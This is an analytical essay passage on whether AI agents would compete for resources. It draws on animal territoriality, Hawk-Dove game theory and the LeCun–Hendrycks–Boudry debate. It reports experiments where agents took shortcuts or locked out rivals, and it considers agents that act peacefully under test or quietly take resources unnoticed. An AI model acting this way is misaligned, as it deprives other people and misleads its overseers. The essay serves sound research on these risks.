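More capable models did not behave consistently better or worse than less capable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 16.7 per cent of runs, about as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which took them in 17.3 per cent. Anthropic's strongest models often reached a truce, but they could also lock rivals out faster.

Greater capability could change behaviour even if a model's values stayed the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues placed a shortcut in every task, whereas a more capable agent could invent its own. If agents take what is useful, having more useful options would tempt them more. But a more capable agent would also get stuck less often, and being stuck raised the rate of shortcut-taking most.

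Good behaviour in tests may also become harder to interpret. In the office tasks, agents clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but an agent can suspect this without writing it down. And if Shulman is right that the motive to attack depends on the chance of victory, an agent might behave peacefully now but differently when it expected to win.

None of these studies tests the full convergence thesis, which is about agents with very different goals. A direct test would give the same agent several unrelated tasks and offer it more of a resource than any task requires. Researchers could then vary how much the extra helps, what the agent must give up to get it, and whether taking it leaves another agent or person with less than they need. If the agent took large amounts for every task, and took less as the extra became less useful, that would be much stronger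 evidence for the thesis than a simulated fight over the last 20 units of energy.

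## What territorial animals can show about artificial agents

Biologists have studied how animals compete for food, space and mates for much longer than anyone has studied AI agents on a shared server. This research has led writers on AI to opposite conclusions.

Some people reason that AI systems will fight over resources because animals do. *Range Analysis and Terrain Preference of Adult Southern White Rhinoceros (Ceratotherium simum)* mapped where rhinos went on a South African reserve and found that no adult male's core area overlapped with another's. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities, and *A 25-Year Retrospective Review of Mortality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports that in the wild these deaths far outnumber killings within a community. If such different animals both drive out rivals, perhaps any agent that needs space and energy would too.

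LeCun and Zador, by contrast, argued in Scientific American that dominance is separate from intelligence, citing orangutans and female Asian elephants as intelligent animals that largely do without it. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar complaint, writing that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016).

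### Whether orangutans seek dominance

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, and asked how else anyone could explain "the lack of domination behavior in non-social animals, such as orangutans". He and Zador were more careful in their article, where they wrote that female orangutans do not seek dominance, but that competing males occasionally fight over females.

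Field studies mostly support the claim about females. In *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*, Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019) report 97 aggressive incidents between females in 7,041 follows of orangutans at Gunung Palung in Borneo. None of the incidents involved physical contact. In one rare exception, described in Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack*, a female and her male partner attacked an older female for 33 minutes, and the older female died. It was the first time researchers had seen orangutans kill another orangutan.

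Adult males behave differently. Some have large cheek pads, called flanges, and a throat sac that lets them make very loud calls. Unflanged males have neither. Of the males that Knott and colleagues had followed for at least five days, 81 per cent had wounds from other orangutans. Males at the site had lost eyes, fingers and toes.

Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, report that flanged males clearly dominated unflanged ones at the same site. When another male approached a male and female who were together, he displaced the first male in 60 per cent of encounters if that male was unflanged and in 10 per cent if he was flanged. No unflanged male ever displaced a flanged one. People see flanged males fight only occasionally. Scott and colleagues recorded just six interactions of any kind between flanged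 males in 3,434 hours of observation, but the wounds show that these rare meetings can be dangerous.

Male orangutans, however, do not necessarily hold territories. In *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*, van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023) found that males ranged well beyond a study area of about 1,000 hectares and that their dominance relations changed even over short periods. *Apes in Space* reports that the ranges of three males overlapped by 89 per cent, although researchers never recorded two of them in the same area on the same day. Loud calls probably help males keep apart. Dominance seems more stable in Sumatra, where, according to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, one flanged male dominates locally and others who call risk attracting him and being chased away.

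LeCun was therefore wrong about adult male orangutans. They spend most of their time alone and still compete for dominance, so a species does not have to be highly social to behave this way. But they compete mainly over mates, so their example alone is no reason to expect the same of a machine, which does not mate. LeCun's mistake is easy to make when using one species to answer a question about something else. Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, documents how outdated accounts of male orangutans persist in writing about human aggression.

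### When an area is worth defending

Male rhinos and male orangutans both fight, but only the rhinos on the reserve kept exclusive areas. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed a general explanation for such differences. Natural selection favours defending a resource when having it exclusively adds more to an animal's survival and reproduction than the effort and danger of keeping others out take away. Defence is not worthwhile if there is plenty for everyone, or if the area is too large to patrol. Many seabirds defend their nests fiercely but not the open sea where they fish.

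Some golden-winged sunbirds defend patches of the flowers whose nectar they drink. Frank Gill and Larry Wolf measured how much energy this uses and how much it saves in Kenya for *Economics of Feeding Territoriality in the Golden-Winged Sunbird* (1975). John Krebs and Nicholas Davies work through the results in their textbook *An Introduction to Behavioural Ecology*. A sunbird uses about 1,000 calories an hour when feeding, 400 when sitting and 3,000 when chasing intruders. (These are small calories, a thousandth of those on food labels.) It needs 4 hours of feeding a day if each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, but only about 2.7 hours if each holds 3.

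Suppose that keeping other birds away raises the nectar in each flower from 2 microlitres to 3. The owner can then spend 1.3 hours a day sitting instead of feeding, which saves 1.3 × (1,000 − 400) = 780 calories. It also spends about 0.28 hours a day chasing intruders instead of sitting, which uses an extra 0.28 × (3,000 − 400) = 728 calories, so defence leaves it only 52 calories a day better off.

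Small changes reverse the result. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical, and the third row assumes that feeding time keeps falling in proportion as nectar increases.

| Situation | Calories saved by defence | Calories spent on defence | Worth defending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence raises nectar from 2 to 3 microlitres | 780 | 728 | Yes |
| The same, with twice as much chasing | 780 | 1,456 | No |
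| Nectar is plentiful, and defence raises it from 4 to 6 | 400 | 728 | No |

Brown's rule also helps explain the orangutans. A male's range can cover up to 4,000 hectares, and females live far apart in it, so he cannot keep every other male away. Feeding stations seem to change this. At two Bornean sites that had them, the most successful male fathered an average of about 57 per cent of the infants with known fathers in a five-year period, compared with about a third at two wild sites. Scott and colleagues suggest that the food draws females together, making them easier for one male to monopolise. The samples are small, and the sites with feeding stations also had veterinary care and formerly captive animals. But if the explanation is right, changing where food is available can greatly affect how much one male controls, even if males are no more eager to dominate.

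The food supply may also affect how much space female orangutans share. *Nutritional Differences between Two Orangutan Habitats* compares two forests in Borneo. The ranges of related females overlapped by 57 per cent in the forest with better food and 38 per cent in the other. The study suggests that less competition for food allows females to share more space.

### Hawks, doves and owners

How much an animal risks by defending something depends on whether its rival fights back. The standard way to analyse this is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed from work with George Price in the early 1970s. In the game, "hawk" and "dove" are two ways of behaving within one species. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks, and two doves share the prize.

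Suppose an animal gains 4 points by winning the prize and loses 10 if injured. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets −3 points on average.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk expects −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p from its next contest, and a dove expects 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = 0.4. Hawks do better than doves and become more common when their share is below 0.4, and they do worse and become rarer when it is above 0.4. The share of hawks therefore settles at 0.4, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury.

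At that point, hawks meet hawks in 16 per cent of contests, and every animal averages 1.2. If all the animals were doves, they would average 2, but a single hawk among them would win 4 every time, so hawks would spread.

If the prize is worth more than the harm from an injury, every animal ends up fighting. With a prize of 12 and the same harm of 10, two hawks average 1 each, which is more than the 0 a dove gets by retreating from a hawk. An animal therefore does better as a hawk whatever the other animal does. The whole population then averages 1, although a population of doves would average 6.

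The calculation applies to any process that makes more successful behaviour more common, not just genetic inheritance. Users who keep switching to whichever AI agent gets more done could be one such process. An animal may never recover from an injury, but an operator can restore a damaged program from a backup. If backups reduced the harm from injury from 10 to 3 while the value of the prize stayed at 4, hawks would take over completely. However, a developer who ran all the agents and cared about their total output would make them all doves.

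Animals can also avoid fights by respecting ownership. Suppose each animal acts as a hawk if it arrived first and as a dove if it arrived second. Two animals that follow this rule never injure each other, and with the original prize of 4, each averages 2 if it is the owner half the time. A hawk among them would get 4 as owner and −3 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. A dove would get 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. Both do worse than the animals that follow the rule, so the rule can last.

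Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In *Territorial Defence in the Speckled Wood Butterfly* (1978), Davies reported that the resident always won, usually after a brief flight. If he removed a resident and let another male settle, the newcomer won when the first one came back. Contests lasted much longer when both males had settled in the same patch. Later researchers proposed that residents may win because sitting in the sun has made them warmer, so the butterflies may not be following a pure convention that the resident wins.

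The longer contests show what can go wrong when both parties believe they are the owner. The copies in Anthropic's shared-machine experiment may have been in a similar position.

A rule that favours whoever came first would suit people, who already own most of what an AI system might want, but it would not hold against every challenger. Suppose the owner is sure to resist, and an AI gains 4 if it wins the fight and loses 10 if it is defeated. If the AI wins with probability w, attacking is worth 4w − 10(1 − w) on average and retreating is worth 0, so it does better by attacking when w is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Against a much stronger challenger, ownership protects people only if something else deters it from taking their property, or if it cares about the harm.

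### When an analogy supports a conclusion

These models explain some animal conflict, but they don't establish that AI systems resemble animals in the ways that matter. The philosopher Mary Hesse gave a standard account of what an analogy needs in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). The features two things share must be causally connected, in the known case, with the feature someone wants to predict in the other, and the known differences must not remove an essential part of that cause.

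For example, suppose two houses on a street are both red, and one burns down because of bad wiring. The fire is a reason to worry about the other house if the same electrician wired both, but not if they share only a colour.

The table compares the likely causes of territorial behaviour in animals with the corresponding facts about AI agents.

| Possible cause | Territorial animal | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
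| Selection | Animals that held resources left more offspring | Developers and users mostly choose which models to keep |
| Inherited drives | Hunger, fear and aggression | None from animal ancestors, though designers can build drives in |
| Bodily needs | It must eat, and death is final | It needs hardware and electricity, but can often stop and restart |
| Training | It learns some things during its life | Training shapes most of what it does |
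| Assigned objective | Usually none | Developers and users give it tasks |
| Gain from excluding others | Depends on the resource and the rivals | Depends on the resource, the rivals and the objective |

An AI system need not have hunger or aggression, so an argument from rhinos and chimpanzees that relies on those traits is weak. A stronger argument is that excluding rivals can be useful to a machine as well as to an animal.

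The differences are also less fixed than LeCun and Zador's article suggests. LeCun himself has proposed giving robots built-in signals that correspond to pain, hunger and fear, including one for low energy reserves. The passage, which appears in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also suggests drives to seek human company and to find people's pain unpleasant, so designers could add the causes of either conflict or restraint. Language models can also pick up human habits because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve.

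The subtitle of the *Scientific American* article claimed that AI did not develop a survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objected that this doesn't follow, because even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, other processes might too. Russell's coffee robot has no evolved instincts but still has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Turner did think a question in the article was good: since people choose the AI's objective, why must that objective reward seeking power?

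Turner also thought LeCun drew too strong a conclusion from orangutans. If orangutans do not seek power, that is some evidence that fairly intelligent minds need not seek it. But they might behave differently if they were more capable, or developers might find it hard to build a machine that works the way they do, and either could be true even if instrumental goals are strong.

Brown's rule suggests a further problem with LeCun's argument. To test whether instrumental goals are weak, we would need an animal that could gain a lot by dominating others, could recognise this, and still did not try. Female orangutans may have little to gain, since they live far apart and eat food spread across the forest.

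*Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, says that even in animals, dominance is often a means to something else, such as better mates or more food. This is right about why such behaviour evolved, but an animal need not know the reason. A sunbird doesn't calculate how much food it will gain before it chases an intruder. Evolution may simply have given it an urge to chase in the right circumstances, so that it treats chasing as worth doing for its own sake. Territorial animals are therefore better evidence about when fighting is useful than about how reasoning would lead an agent to fight.

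### Selection by breeders and by competition

LeCun and Zador's argument also assumes that AI systems do not go through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, pass on their traits, and survive and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. AI models vary, new versions build on older ones, and companies drop models that perform badly. Hendrycks argues that competition will lead companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI systems and adopt the most effective agents they can. He expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

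The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that whether selection produces selfishness depends on the kind of selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of their joint article, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection. He points out that dog breeding also meets them, yet has produced mostly friendly animals. Breeders do not let dogs that attack people reproduce. Boudry thinks that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfishness.

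Biologists define domestication by control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry considers AI systems fully domesticated for now, because people decide which models to develop and release. If a chatbot encourages suicide, its maker rushes to correct it. He also denies that fierce competition between companies must produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers demand it. He argues that even hostile governments have no use for an AI that turns on its makers.

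This is a good reply to the claim that competition will make AI systems selfish towards their users, but it is much less reassuring about everyone else. Boudry mentions that breeders selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals but not towards their guardians. A company might similarly want an agent that obeys its staff and takes computing time from its rivals. Passengers pay for safe flights because they are on the plane, but the people who lose resources to an agent may not be its customers.

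Selection by people also works only on what they can detect. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which Darwin contrasted with nature's power to act on every internal organ. Boudry uses it to introduce the difference between breeding and blind selection, but it also points to a weakness in his argument. If an agent gets better-looking results by taking resources in ways that nobody notices, its users will select for that behaviour without meaning to.

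Users don't have to catch every agent that takes resources from others to stop such agents from becoming more common. Suppose 10 per cent of agents quietly do this, and their better results lead users to make 10 per cent more copies of them than of other agents in each round. After 24 rounds, they are more than half of all agents. If users also catch and remove a fraction d of them in each round, the ratio of these agents to the others is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) each time, so it shrinks if d is above about 9 per cent. Users need to catch a larger fraction when the behaviour brings a bigger advantage.

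Hendrycks and Boudry partly disagree about how long people will control which AIs are selected. Boudry accepts that superintelligent AIs could develop a desire for dominance if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. In early 2025, he saw no sign that developers were moving toward creating such an environment. But human control can weaken gradually. A company could keep the formal right to approve each new model while relying on other AI systems to design it, test it and recommend its release.

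In a follow-up, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. He says a model has no interests of its own because its behaviour does not come from a cycle in which some agent's survival is at stake. He grants that the appearance can be worrying enough, and for competition over resources it often is. A person who loses electricity to a machine loses just as much if the machine was following an assigned objective and had no interest in its own survival.

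### Species that help each other

Even among animals, rivals and predators are a biased sample, because they leave out mutualism, in which two species both gain from their relationship. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, some of which could easily swallow them. The larger fish gain more from regular cleaning than from one small meal. The cleaners would often rather eat the larger fish's healthy mucus, but some of the larger fish chase a cleaner that bites. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that cleaners cooperate better after being punished this way.

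Predators can also hold back from attacking to gain another benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk through herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone, although they could kill them. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of their attempts among the monkeys and 25 per cent elsewhere. The benefit to the monkeys is less clear, so this may not be strict mutualism, but it shows that a stronger species does not always attack when it can.

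Most pairs of species live together without one destroying the other, but it would be just as hasty to conclude from this that an AI system would cooperate with people or ignore them. Even indifference can do harm, as it did when people cleared the habitat of many rainforest species. Whether the causes of peace would be present matters more than how common peace is in nature. The wrasse, for example, survives because it offers a service that a larger fish can't easily get by eating it.

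A useful partner can also become replaceable. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors and lorries took over most of their work. People bred fewer horses because they needed fewer, not because they had become hostile to them. Thompson's superintelligence would likewise spare people only while it needed their work.

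### Using the model without the animals

Brown's comparison of gains and losses can apply to machines, despite their many differences from animals, because an agent only has to respond to those gains and losses. It may do so because it plans ahead, has learned from rewards, or comes from a line of models that users selected. The apple-gathering agents that Leibo and colleagues trained had no evolved aggression, but they attacked each other mainly when apples were scarce, as Brown's rule would predict.

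The rule needs different figures for real AI systems. A sunbird has to chase away each intruder, while an agent that controls a server can keep everyone out by changing a password once. When defence takes less effort, more resources are worth defending. But many digital resources are also easy to copy or rent, so an agent may gain less from excluding others than a bird with one patch of flowers does. The agent may gain nothing if the owners can restore their access or cut off the agent's.

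The benefits also depend on what the agent values. Biologists can measure an animal's gains and losses by how they affect its survival and reproduction, but no single measure works for every AI system.

The sunbird's objective is also bounded. It needs a certain amount of energy each day, and extra nectar helps mainly by letting it finish sooner, so defence stops being worthwhile when nectar is plentiful. Suppose instead that an agent aims to collect as much nectar as possible and values every microlitre equally. For this agent, raising the amount in each flower from 4 microlitres to 6 is worth twice as much as raising it from 2 to 3. If defending either patch takes the same effort, the agent has more reason to defend the rich patch than the poor one.
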